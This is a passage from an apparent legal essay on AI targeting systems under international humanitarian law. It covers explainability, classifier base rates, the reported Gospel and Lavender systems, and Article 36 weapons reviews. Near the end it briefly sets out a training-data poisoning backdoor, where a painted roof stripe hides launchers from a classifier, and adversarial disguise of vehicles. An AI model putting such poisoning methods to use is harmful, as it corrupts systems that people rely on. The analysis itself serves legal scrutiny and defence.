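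A dog's handler is also usually close enough to call it off. The handler of a weapon that flies alone has to use their skill when deciding whether to launch it. Wood accepts this, since he says that knowing when an agent will misbehave limits where people may send it. However, the handler may have to judge conditions at launch that are new to both the handler and the weapon, and familiarity with the weapon helps least in those conditions.

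Wood's argument also relies heavily on the assumptions that armed forces act in good faith, test their systems extensively, set them to risk missing a real target rather than hitting a false one, and do not let them keep learning in the field. An army that did all of this would have removed many of the dangers that worry Kwik and Van Engers, but an army could still say that its operators knew their system well without doing any of it.

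### What a test record leaves out

Gunners also depend on test results. Their range tables began with trial firings, but engineers could use physics to extend them to colder days or higher altitudes. No comparable theory exists for the launcher classifier, so engineers cannot use good results in daylight and in snow to calculate how accurate it will be in snow at dusk.

An explanation could help to fill this gap before the weapon is launched. Salmanowitz (2018) wrote *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* as DARPA was about to assess the first phase of its explainable AI research programme. She pictured operators watching a weapon in simulated battles and learning from its explanations which cues it detects, which it ranks highest, and how it responds to something new. They would then decide what to delegate to it. On this view, the explanations inform the forecast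 made at launch, so it doesn't matter that nobody can read one in flight.

Knowing how a weapon identifies targets can help a commander predict mistakes that its test record would not show. In a scenario that Persi Paoli and colleagues devised for UNIDIR, an army plans to strike troops gathering near a border, in an area with farming villages. They ask whether an autonomous weapon would identify a concentration of troops by the size of the group alone. A commander who learns that it would can foresee mistakes at a market, a funeral or a bus stop, even if nobody has tested the weapon on any of them.

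The benefit depends on whether the explanation accurately reflects how the weapon selects targets. If the weapon responds to group size but its explanations mention uniforms, the commander will send it to a crowded market with more confidence. Salmanowitz made her argument conditional on the success of DARPA's programme and similar research.

Wood could accept most of this, since he already values explanations in design and testing. The remaining dispute is about who should have the knowledge. If only the engineers know that the weapon relies on group size, the commander still won't know to avoid the market. Telling users about a weapon's weaknesses, as Kwik and Van Engers insist, therefore matters even if no commander ever sees a heatmap.

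Test records have another limitation, because copies of a system share its errors. Kwik and Van Engers mention this danger when several identical systems are in the field. If ten human crews each watch a different road, and each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of mistaking a farm lorry for a launcher, the chance that all ten do so is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion. If ten aircraft carry the same network, with the same error rate, and meet the same kind of lorry in the same light, they will probably all respond alike, so the chance of ten mistakes is close to 1 in 100. The average number of mistakes is 0.1 in both cases, so the error rate alone does not distinguish them.

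Soldiers who trained together share some bad habits, so human crews are not fully independent. But they differ in eyesight, experience and caution, and one crew may radio the others. Ten copies of a network are identical unless the engineers make them differ.

A good test record can also mislead because testers choose conditions they think are representative, and an enemy will look for the ones in which the weapon fails. A condition that caused problems in 1% of tests may be present in every attack once the enemy knows about it. Kwik and Van Engers therefore want commanders to ask which countermeasures they can foresee and how reliable the weapon would be against them.

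An enemy who only wants to hide may still endanger civilians. Kwik and Van Engers describe an enemy who unwittingly causes the software to misclassify a civilian while trying to mask himself from it. For example, soldiers might hang camouflage netting over a road to conceal their launchers, and the classifier might then classify every farm lorry that drives beneath it as military. Neither side would have intended this error, and the test record would not have shown that it could happen.

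### Two weapons with the same average

A made-up example shows what knowledge of a weapon's failures is worth. An army can attack a target with either of two weapons. Weapon A always kills one civilian. Weapon B kills none in 99 uses out of 100 and kills 100 in the remaining one. The expected number of deaths, in the mathematical sense of the long-run average, is the same:

A: 1 × 1 = 1

B: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1

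Suppose that, given the value of the target, up to five civilian deaths would not be excessive and more than five would be, although the law contains no such figure. If the commander knows only the averages, both weapons appear to stay within this limit. That conclusion is debatable because the treaty doesn't say that "expected" means the average. Someone who takes it to mean the most likely result will prefer B, which usually kills nobody. Someone who thinks a commander must answer for any serious, known risk may reject B because of the one use in a hundred.

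Now suppose the engineers discover that all of B's failures happen in fog. Of every 100 missions, ten take place in fog and one of those ten fails. At 100 deaths per failure, the expected number of deaths on a foggy mission is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Later the engineers find that the exact trigger is a column of civilian lorries in fog, and that B fails whenever one is present.

| What the commander knows | Expected deaths with A | Expected deaths with B |
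|---|---|---|
| Only the averages | 1 | 1 |
| There is fog | 1 | 10 |
| There is no fog | 1 | 0 |
| There is fog, with a column of lorries | 1 | 100 |

The lawful choice between the two weapons depends on the weather. On a clear day the commander should use B, because Article 57 requires the means that minimise civilian harm and A would kill someone unnecessarily. In fog, B would be disproportionate, so the commander should use A or wait. Because the law judges each attack separately, a commander who knows only the averages over a hundred attacks has no basis for either decision.

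The table does not show why fog defeats B. To that extent the example supports Wood, because the commander needs to know the conditions under which B fails but not the mechanism. Partial knowledge is also useful, since knowing about the fog is enough to decide what to do on nine days out of ten, even before anyone has identified the lorries.

Testers would have difficulty discovering that fog causes B to fail. If B fails once in a hundred uses, there is a 37% chance that a hundred trials will include no failures. If one trial does fail, it will differ from the successful ones in many ways, including the weather, the hour, the road surface and the vehicles in view. An explanation of what the network responded to in that trial could help the engineers choose which of these to test next. Without it, they might still find the cause, but only after many more trials.

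Ignorance can also make an attack appear lawful. If two commanders launch B in the same fog, the one who knows about the fault expects ten deaths, and the attack is unlawful, while the one who knows only the average expects one death, and the attack appears lawful. The duty to take feasible precautions reduces this advantage, because an army that could easily have found the fault can hardly rely on never having looked. The duty helps less if the fault was hard to find.

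An enemy can also change conditions so that an average that was correct in tests no longer holds in war. If smoke affects B in the same way as fog, the enemy can light fires before every attack and raise the average over all missions from one death to ten.

### Performance against explainability

Armies could simply require explanations if these did not reduce a weapon's performance. Kwik and Van Engers assume that they do, and ask in a later chapter, *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), what the law requires if an army can improve one only by reducing the other. The Asser Institute (2024), a research centre for international law in The Hague, describes the legal dilemma as a choice between a simpler model, which makes the weapon less reliable, and a more complex one, which makes it harder to hold users accountable for the weapon's errors.

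Their answer is that IHL sets a minimum for each. A weapon must perform well enough and be explainable enough, and once it meets both conditions, performance takes priority. If P stands for performance and X for explainability, an army should choose the model with the highest P among those for which

P ≥ P(min) and X ≥ X(min).

Suppose the army has three versions of the launcher classifier. A set of readable rules finds 80 of every 100 launchers. A neural network finds 97, but nobody can tell a commander when it is likely to fail. A mixed design, in which a network detects shapes and readable rules do the rest, finds 92, and its engineers can list its main weaknesses. If the law required a classifier to find at least 90 and commanders to have such a list, only the mixed design would qualify. If the engineers later produced a reliable list for the network as well, the army should switch to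 the network, even though the mixed design would still be easier to explain.

This framing is sensible because it requires an army to have enough explainability, not the maximum. But the guideline is qualitative and sets no minimum figures. P must also include more than the share of launchers found. A classifier that finds 97 launchers and mistakenly marks 40 farm lorries performs worse, in law, than one that finds 92 launchers and marks two lorries.

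A deeper problem is that the two quantities are not independent. The army measures P in tests, but whether the result holds in the field depends on what the network has learned. If it has learned to look for netting, its score of 97 will fall sharply when the enemy stops using netting, and nobody can foresee this without some understanding of the network. Explainability is therefore partly a way to check the performance figure. The minimum should probably rise the more a mission differs from the tests.

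Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but her case rests mainly on tables of meaningful facts, which a drone camera does not supply. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) takes a middle position on finance, arguing that the trade-off exists but is not always linear and depends heavily on context. Engineers can test whether the trade-off exists for a given weapon by building an interpretable version and comparing it with the black box. If the interpretable version performs as well, the army does not have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. An army that never built one cannot know whether it had to make that choice.

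If an opaque weapon killed half as many civilians as any alternative, a minimum explainability requirement would keep it out of service, and more civilians would die. Kwik and Van Engers admit that giving up performance seems counterintuitive if better performance could save lives, but they maintain that a state may not sacrifice all interpretability for it.

Their position is most convincing where the evidence of superior performance is weakest. A ship's gun that has shot down test missiles over open water for twenty years will face much the same task in war, so its record may be all that a captain needs. The same record would be a less reliable guide to a weapon that targets vehicles among villages, against an enemy who changes tactics every month. Whether a commander can rely on prediction alone therefore depends on how stable the weapon's surroundings are, which neither side of the debate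 emphasizes enough.

### The convoy in the Lambda Pass

Persi Paoli and colleagues wrote their scenarios after consulting military, technical and legal experts. The scenarios describe invented conflicts in some detail, list conditions that users can vary, and pose legal questions without answering them. One of the most difficult scenarios is set in a mountain valley called the Lambda Pass, during a war between the states of Alpha and Beta.

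Before dawn, Alpha detects a small group of Beta vehicles spread out along a mountain road, carrying munitions and heavy equipment towards the front. There are a few houses nearby, people sometimes pass on foot, and light commercial vehicles carry goods between the villages. Fog is common. Alpha's forces may attack only military objectives that they have positively identified. The convoy will soon enter a stretch where the terrain severely limits observation from above. In one variant, only an autonomous weapon could still stop it there, and in another, electronic interference cuts the data link.

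A commander may have to release a weapon that nobody can watch or recall. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what the decision maker needs to know about the system's capabilities, and whether its makers designed and tested it for fog, low cloud and strong winds.

Suppose Alpha has retrained the armed aircraft's classifier to recognise munitions trucks. The classifier did well in fog on open roads and in clear weather on wooded mountain roads, but nobody has tested it in fog on a wooded mountain road. Wood's handler cannot predict what the aircraft will do there and should not release it. By Kwik and Van Engers' standard, the commander lacks a reasonable understanding of how it will work there, so both approaches lead to the same decision.

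They differ over what might fill the gap. Both would accept more tests. But the engineers might also examine the network and find that it recognises trucks mainly by engine heat and the spacing between vehicles. In the scenario, fog and wind can blur the thermal image, which would leave only the spacing. Village traders who drive the pass in a loose line before dawn would be spaced the same way. This finding would be a strong reason not to launch, even without further tests.

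A reassuring finding would count for less. If the engineers found that the network relied on the shape of the cargo bed, which stays visible in fog, the commander would still want tests, because the network might fail in some way the analysis had missed. Explanations are more useful for ruling out an attack than for approving one, because one well-supported way for the weapon to cause disaster is enough reason to withhold it, while launching it requires confidence about all such ways.

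The shortage of time makes little difference to this. Article 57 requires what is feasible, and another drone pass may not be feasible when the convoy is minutes from the blind stretch. But Alpha had months to find out how its weapon behaves in fog, which is frequent in these mountains, so the urgency that morning doesn't excuse its failure to do so. If nobody knows how the weapon will behave, Alpha has to strike by other means while it can still see and identify the trucks, or let them go. The military value of stopping the convoy is a reason to want a better weapon, but it doesn't help the commander determine who is in the vehicles.

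In another scenario, a Beta supply convoy drives through farmland among civilian traffic. Alpha believes that one of the convoy's commercial vehicles is carrying specialised munitions or parts for air defences, but cannot tell which one. A perfect explanation of the classifier would not help, because the cargo is not visible in the image. Even a commander who fully understood the weapon and could predict its effects would need other information to establish that a particular lorry is a lawful target.

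## Checking a target that an AI system recommends

An officer who approves each strike may still have time to look for that other information, and Article 57 requires the officer to do so as far as feasible. The duty includes checking that the target does not have special protection, as hospitals do. A software recommendation can prompt this verification and may also form part of it, depending on what the officer receives with the recommendation.

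### The duty to verify and the rule on doubt

The treaty doesn't define "feasible". In a 1989 declaration, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, Algeria interprets the word to mean feasible given the circumstances and the information and means available at the time. Those means now include software, so if an officer can click on a flagged vehicle to see which intelligence reports raised its score, and has a minute to spare, reading them is feasible.

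Feasible checks will often leave some doubt. The presumption of civilian status in Article 50 cannot mean that the slightest doubt forbids an attack, because officers are rarely certain. In the Galić case, the ICTY asked whether someone with the attacker's information could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold of certainty, partly because armed forces do not select targets that way. If a system marks a target green at a confidence score of 0.9, somebody chose that threshold, because the treaty does not set a number.

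The presumption for objects is narrower. Dinstein points out in *Distinction and Loss* that an enemy can turn any civilian object, even a church or a hospital, into a military objective by using it for military purposes. The presumption in Article 52 applies when it is unclear whether the enemy is using such a place in this way. An officer looking at a shape under netting is instead unsure what the object is, and it is not obvious that the presumption covers a vehicle that may never have been civilian. This uncertainty matters less because the duty to verify applies to every target, and the driver is a person whose own status is in doubt for as long as the vehicle may be a farm lorry.

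### What "90% accurate" leaves out

Suppose an army's drones film 10,000 vehicles in a district, and 100 of them are launchers. The launcher classifier flags 90% of the launchers and, by mistake, 5% of everything else:

launchers flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90

other vehicles flagged: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

share of flagged vehicles that are launchers: 90 ÷ (90 + 495) = 90 ÷ 585 ≈ 15%

In this district, more than eight in ten of the classifier's flags are wrong, even though the software works as its engineers promised. Other vehicles outnumber launchers by 99 to 1, so misclassifying even a small share of them produces far more flags than correctly identifying most of the launchers. An officer who has heard that the classifier is "90% accurate" will probably assume that nine flags in ten are right.

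The phrase is ambiguous. Here 90% is the share of launchers that the classifier finds, but it could also mean the share of flags that are right, or the share of all vehicles that the classifier sorts correctly. This classifier is 95% accurate by the last measure, because it sorts 90 launchers and 9,405 other vehicles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate by the same measure.

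To correct the error, the officer needs the share of launchers that the classifier finds (s), the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags (f), and the share of launchers among the vehicles it films (p). Then

share of flags that are right = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Engineers can measure s and f in advance, although both will change with weather and terrain. No test of the software can supply p, which is a fact about the district and has to come from intelligence. It makes a large difference:

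| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Test footage can hide the problem because engineers tend to include plenty of launchers in it. If half of the test images show a launcher, about 95% of the flags will be right.

The army can also make the classifier stricter. Suppose at a higher threshold it finds only 60 of the 100 launchers but wrongly flags just 0.5% of the other vehicles, or about 50. Now 55% of the flags are right, and the officer has 110 vehicles to check instead of 585. But the classifier misses 40 launchers instead of 10. An officer who knows the error rates but not the threshold at which the engineers measured them can still be badly misled.

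### A score, a reason or independent evidence

A score is useful for deciding which vehicles to look at first. In the district with 100 launchers, that is its only use, because nobody could reasonably believe that a vehicle is a launcher when the chance is 15%.

Two independent sources that are each quite weak can be strong evidence together. Suppose a receiver picks up a military radio signal at 80% of launchers and, because soldiers are sometimes nearby, at 2% of other vehicles. It will pick up a signal at 72 of the 90 launchers that the classifier flagged and at about 10 of the 495 other vehicles it flagged. Of the vehicles with both a flag and a signal, 88% are launchers.

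This check works only if the radio data and the classifier err independently. If the engineers had already fed the radio data into the classifier, it would have flagged many vehicles because they had a signal, and checking for the signal again would add little. In the extreme case, where the classifier relied on the signal alone, all 585 flagged vehicles would have one, and the chance that a given vehicle was a launcher would still be 15%.

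An explanation of the score is most useful here. If it lists the radio signal among the factors behind the flag, the officer knows that the intercept is not independent confirmation and can ask for another drone pass. An unfaithful explanation that left out the signal would encourage the officer to count it twice. An explanation cannot raise the 15% by itself, however, because a heatmap will highlight something in the false alarms too.

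A second scenario from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB illustrates the division of labour. An airborne sensor detects a group of people approaching a military camp. The software lists the features behind its assessment but gives similar confidence to "playing" and "running", and somewhat less to "digging". The officer can't establish from this explanation who the people are, but can see that the assessment is uncertain, so the officer turns a camera on the group and sees children at play. The scenario is invented, and a real camp might not have a spare camera, but it is right to use the explanation to find what is uncertain and then look for evidence to settle it.

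An officer verifying a target always needs evidence beyond the system's score, and also needs an explanation of the score when they could not otherwise tell whether that evidence is independent. If a classifier uses only images, a radio intercept is obviously independent, so no explanation is necessary. But when a system merges dozens of data feeds, nobody can tell what would count as independent confirmation without knowing which data the system used. This requires a reliable list of the inputs that mattered, not a full account of how the network works.

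### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known dispute about such checks concerns two systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects as possible targets, while Lavender deals with people.

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation with Local Call, drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. It quoted Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, who said an AI system had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war, whereas the army had at times produced 50 in a year. A source from the unit that prepared the targets said the staff had no time to look into each one deeply and that their superiors judged them by how many they generated.

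+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews by the same two outlets with six unnamed intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's results without examining the underlying intelligence, after staff had checked several hundred of the marked people and found the system right about 90% of the time. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on this, enough to hear whether a voice was male. A separate assessment of the expected civilian harm followed.

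The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. The IDF (2024) explanation of the two tools, last updated in October 2026, describes them as aids that help analysts cross-reference intelligence. IDF rules require an analyst to examine the basis of a Habsora suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target, and a commander to decide on the strike. They also forbid using either tool as the sole basis for a target. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" and denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It also told the Washington Post, in a report that the NZ Herald republished, that such tools had if anything reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate. The IDF's 2024 explanation gives no error rate or checking time to compare with the unnamed officers' figures.

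The accounts may conflict partly because the military describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they say they did in the first weeks of the war. But some of the military's earlier statements fit the critics' account better than its present one. In November 2023 its spokesperson said that Habsora used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". In footage of a 2023 lecture obtained by +972, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranked them and applied a threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it uses AI for such predictions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce more targets.

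Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that the evidence points to more concern with speed than with accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully test the reported claims without access to the systems.

The reported 90% is a different quantity from the classifier's 90% in the example above. It is the share of marked people whom the checkers considered correct, so it already takes account of how rare militants are. If it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them were mistakes. There are several reasons to doubt that it did:

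- The officers said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets. A figure from one threshold does not carry over to a lower one, as the fall from 55% to 15% in the launcher example shows.
- The checkers reportedly confirmed "affiliation with Hamas", which also governed Gaza. One source said that the training data had included civil defence workers. A rescue worker could match the system's labels and still be a civilian in law.
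- Israel put the number of Hamas members at about 30,000, according to +972's earlier investigation, and 90% of 37,000 is 33,300. Even with members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad added, Lavender would have had to find nearly every militant in Gaza. It seems likelier that the definition had widened, that the estimate was too low, or that the 90% no longer held.

Checking a target's sex could not have caught all of these mistakes. If half of the ten people wrongly marked in every hundred were women, the check would remove five and leave five civilian men. One officer said that a common error arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, who would pass the check. Emelie Andersin argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that such a superficial check can never satisfy the principle of distinction. If the reporting is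 accurate, she is right, because being male is not evidence of belonging to an armed group. One source said that the army treated mistakes "statistically", but the presumption of civilian status protects each person separately, so a low average error rate does not satisfy it.

The military's written procedure is much closer to what verification requires. It requires the analyst to consider the sources behind a suggestion, and to add other information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". This qualification is a weakness, because an analyst who only rereads the same intercepts adds an independent judgment but no independent evidence. If the phone has changed hands, the analyst and the software may both be wrong for the same reason. The procedure also depends on some explainability, since an analyst can't examine the basis of a suggestion that comes only as a number.

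An analyst who could see the basis for a rating might spot factors that the war had made worthless as evidence. *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that +972 attributes to the then commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests that frequently changing phones or addresses could raise a person's rating. The reporting does not establish that Lavender used these factors. By late November 2023, the war had displaced some 1.7 million people in Gaza, so a change of address indicated almost nothing. An analyst who saw "three addresses since October" listed as a reason for a rating of 92 could dismiss that reason, which would be impossible if the system showed only the rating.

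One of the officers defended the short checks by saying that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant. Time does limit what is feasible. Checking the 585 flagged vehicles would take a little over three hours at 20 seconds each, and nearly 98 hours at ten minutes each. The enemy sets the deadline when a launcher is about to fire. But when an army has a long list of names to check, the time pressure arises largely because it has chosen a low threshold and a high rate of attack, and it could check each target properly by attacking fewer.

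### Language models in targeting work

The role of language models in targeting is harder to establish. All Israel News reports that the Israeli military uses systems modelled on GPT, the technology behind ChatGPT, to sort and analyse Arabic-language traffic online, which is intelligence work rather than target selection. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's 2025 paper sketches a design for a chat assistant that would help an operator identify an eligible target, with the rules of engagement "implicitly" taken into account. Neither source shows that a language model has recommended a target that an armed force then attacked.

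An AI tool built for analysis can come to be used for targeting without anyone planning it. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, recount that the Pentagon's Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and that its operators' experiments led to its use for targeting. They also list Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies working with the United States or its allies on military AI. A model that an army acquires to summarise reports could also come to be used for targeting, which raises the separate question of whether it then needs a new legal review.

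The main danger of verifying a target from a model's fluent summary is that one source can look like several. Suppose three intelligence reports place a launcher in a barn, but the first relies on a single farmer and the other two repeat it. If the model writes that three reports confirm the location, an officer may take this as strong corroboration, whereas someone reading the originals might notice the same phrases in all three. The summary should therefore link to each report and identify where that report's information came from, and the officer has to open the links.

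An assistant causes a similar difficulty when it applies rules without stating them. If it misinterprets a rule of engagement and therefore treats a vehicle as an eligible target, the officer can correct the mistake only if the assistant states which rule it applied and to what facts.

### Human sources are opaque too

Armies have long attacked targets on the word of people whose reasoning nobody can inspect. An informant may name a neighbour to settle a feud, and an experienced analyst may be unable to say why a pattern of movement looks suspicious. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025), which covers cognitive bias, argues that decision-makers need to understand how intelligence analysis works in order to comply with the law. A senior officer who had used Lavender told +972 that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two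 days earlier. His view has some merit, because grief can distort judgment and an army can measure a classifier's error rate, whereas few informants have a known one.

The usual reply is that officers can question people and hold them to account. They can ask an informant when he saw the launcher, where he was standing and how he knew it wasn't a crane. Analysts may lose their careers for signing a careless assessment, so they have a motive to admit uncertainty. Assaad and Dorsey therefore consider models unsuitable for military decisions if people cannot interrogate their reasoning.

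An informant and a network differ less in how they can be questioned than this reply suggests. People also invent reasons for judgments they reached in other ways, and an informant's answers are valuable mainly because they contain details that someone else can check. Engineers can test a network by rerunning the same frame with different parts hidden, and they can do this many more times than an informant would tolerate being questioned. The officer on duty usually cannot do this unless the army has built it into the software.

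Accountability is the stronger part of the reply. Nobody can discipline a classifier, and Assaad and Dorsey stress that the commander remains responsible for verifying the target whatever technology the army uses. But holding the commander or analyst responsible improves decisions only if that person has a real chance of noticing a mistake. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target said he had added nothing except a stamp of approval.

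The comparison with human sources supports holding AI systems to the same standard. No careful officer would order a strike solely on the word of an informant who had been wrong 85 times in 100, and a flag from the launcher classifier in the example deserves no more trust. Officers may still trust it more because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An army can look for this bias in its own records. A headquarters that properly verified all 585 flagged vehicles would reject about 495 of them. If it approved 560, at least 470 of the approvals were wrong, even if the records showed thorough checks.

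## What a weapons review needs to know about an AI system

An officer checking the launcher classifier's flags needs to know its error rates, the threshold at which the engineers measured them, and which intelligence is used to calculate the scores. The army can establish all of this long before a drone takes off, and part of that work belongs to the legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

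In the 1970s, some states drafting the treaty wanted an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea found little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Each state therefore reviews its own weapons and usually keeps the results secret.

### How many states do it, and whether custom requires it

Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review weapons, although more than 170 are party to the treaty. The figure comes from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), which lists only Australia and New Zealand as known reviewers in the Asia–Pacific region. Secrecy makes the true number uncertain, but Buchan infers that many parties probably don't meet their obligation.

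Some governments compare their weapons review procedures. The UK government (2016) described a forum where fourteen states did so, and *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting in Geneva, the third Australia convened, where officials presented their national practice. Attending such a meeting doesn't show that a state reviews its weapons.

It is hard to tell whether customary law also requires reviews, partly because so many states have joined the treaty that few remain outside it whose conduct could show that they feel bound anyway. Courts sometimes treat very wide participation in a treaty as evidence of custom, and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 already contained a similar duty. But Buchan objects that few parties seem to carry out reviews, and that the only two non-parties known to do so, the United States and Israel, have not accepted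 that custom obliges them. Israel says only that reviews are the best way for a state to avoid using unlawful means.

A more promising basis is Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. Buchan thinks this obliges every state to review a weapon before fielding it. He considers the duty narrower than Article 36, which also applies during study and development and requires review against all other international law that binds the state. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, stress that Article 1 is wider in other ways, because it isn't confined to weapons, means and methods, or to the period before use. It therefore suits software that changes after an army has fielded it. Both readings can be right, but neither establishes how thorough a review must be for a state not bound by Article 36.

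### Weapons, means and methods

A weapon is usually understood as an instrument that can carry out an attack, meaning an act of violence against the enemy. Some states include software that only deletes data or disables a network. The term also covers integral parts of a weapon system. Buchan gives the example, taken from the Netherlands and Switzerland, of a targeting sensor in a missile system. He treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because it identifies and engages incoming rockets in one unbroken sequence. By the same reasoning, the launcher classifier becomes part of the weapon once the army installs it in the armed aircraft, so reviewers have to examine it as well as the warhead.

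A means of warfare is equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack but is not itself a weapon. A method is the general way in which a force uses its weapons, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones, and does not include the tactics of a particular unit.

The classifier on the officer's screen is a harder case because it only recommends. Buchan argues that decision-support systems are means of warfare if they inform targeting. He includes Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? (an Israeli system that tracks people to their homes), even though people make the final decision. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate falls outside the duty to review.

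The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 Army regulation that Buchan quotes limits a weapon system to the weapon and those components that directly injure or damage. Under that definition, software that proposes a target needs no review. One reason for this limit is that lawyers long used "means" as another word for weapons. Another is that an officer still has to apply the rules on attacks to every recommendation. A broader definition might also extend the duty to review to every radio and spreadsheet in a headquarters.

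The broader reading is nevertheless better for tools that propose or rank targets. Article 36 lists "means" separately from "weapon", so "means" should cover things that "weapon" does not. The officer's decision is also a poor substitute for a review, because the officer can't measure error rates or search for weaknesses while on duty. If the army reviewed the network only when it went into the aircraft, officers could spend years approving its recommendations without being given a list of its faults. This argument is about how to read the treaty, and it doesn't show that a state outside the treaty breaks the law by leaving such tools out of its reviews.

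### When a review is due and who conducts it

The duty to review a weapon begins as soon as a state studies it. The review can be light at that stage, and reviewers examine the weapon more closely as its design takes shape. A state that buys a weapon has to conduct its own review even if the seller's government has approved the weapon. Buchan's reasons are that sellers' impressive claims about accuracy may be wrong, and that the buyer may combine the weapon with equipment or tactics the seller never considered. The United Kingdom reviews even equipment that is already in service with another country's forces.

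If a state develops surveillance software for its police, the review is due when the state decides to use it in war. The same approach fits a language model that an army acquired to summarise reports and now wants to use to propose targets. But the army may never formally decide on a new use. When operators find one by experimenting, as they did with Project Maven, nobody formally notifies the lawyers, so the army has to make someone responsible for noticing new uses.

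Article 36 doesn't require a particular body to conduct the review. Some states have standing committees, but a single official or, in principle, a commander with a legal adviser can also do it. Buchan doubts that commanders in the field could review complex AI properly, because they usually lack the technical knowledge and cannot consult the engineers.

### Which law applies, and the possible results

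Reviewers first ask whether a specific rule bans or restricts the weapon, such as the ban on lasers designed to blind people. Then they turn to the general rules, which prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Kwik and Van Engers recount that the ICTY regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket launcher as indiscriminate because nobody could direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. Reviewers also need to consider human rights and environmental law. An AI system for mass surveillance might comply with every rule on attacks and still violate civilians' right to privacy.

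Reviewers assess whether a weapon is lawful in its normal or expected use, since people can misuse any weapon. Other officials judge its ethics, cost and efficiency.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) applies the ban on indiscriminate weapons to opaque AI. The ICRC argues that using a system amounts to "blind firing" if the system prevents its user from understanding, predicting or explaining its output. This is convincing when nobody can predict what the weapon will do, but much less so when its behaviour is predictable and nobody can explain it, because the user still knows where the fire will go.

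Under Article 36, reviewers must determine whether the law would prohibit a weapon "in some or all circumstances", so they can approve it with conditions. Buchan's example is an autonomous incendiary weapon, which a reviewer could allow against structures and empty vehicles but not against people.

This leads to Buchan's main proposal, that reviewers should also tell commanders how to use the system lawfully. He imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well when it drives slowly over firm ground in good weather, but much worse at speed over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist for commanders. For Where's Daddy?, which leads to strikes on homes, Buchan thinks a reviewer must warn of the risk of excessive civilian harm, require a careful estimate before each attack, and remind commanders to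 consider waiting or using a smaller munition.

This is a sensible use of a review, because whoever launches the weapon will rarely have time to read a test report. But the commander has to be able to tell whether a condition is met, a requirement Buchan doesn't discuss. A commander can apply "not in fog", but someone who has never seen the training data can't apply "not where the images differ from the training data", even though it may describe the real weakness more accurately.

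### Why opaque systems are hard to review

Reviewers can work out from a rocket launcher's measurements why its rockets scatter, but with a neural network they may have excellent test results and no technical explanation for them. Buchan warns that compliance may then be "more luck than judgement". He adds that engineers may have trained the system on biased or artificial data, and that an enemy may deceive it, for example by altering a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport.

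Goussac and Liivoja point to sabotage during training, which tests under normal conditions might not reveal. Suppose an enemy slips images into the classifier's training set that show launchers with a white stripe on the roof, all labelled "no launcher". The enemy can then hide any launcher by painting a white stripe on its roof. Testers would not discover this unless they happened to include a launcher with the same stripe.

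Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, reviewers may have to restrict the system to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control, and may have to reject it if those limits are not enough. The ICRC likewise concludes that an autonomous weapon must be "understandable, predictable and explainable" to the reviewer, who has to anticipate how it will operate.

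Anticipation, however, requires only prediction. Legal requirements that apply after an attack, which the ICRC also mentions, are a separate reason for wanting explanations. The 2025 Lieber Institute article suggests that explanation and prediction are more closely linked, arguing that without an explanation it is difficult, "if not impossible", to assess how reliable a system is. "Impossible" is too strong, because people can measure the reliability of something they don't understand if they are careful about what they have measured.

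### What 300 trials without a failure show

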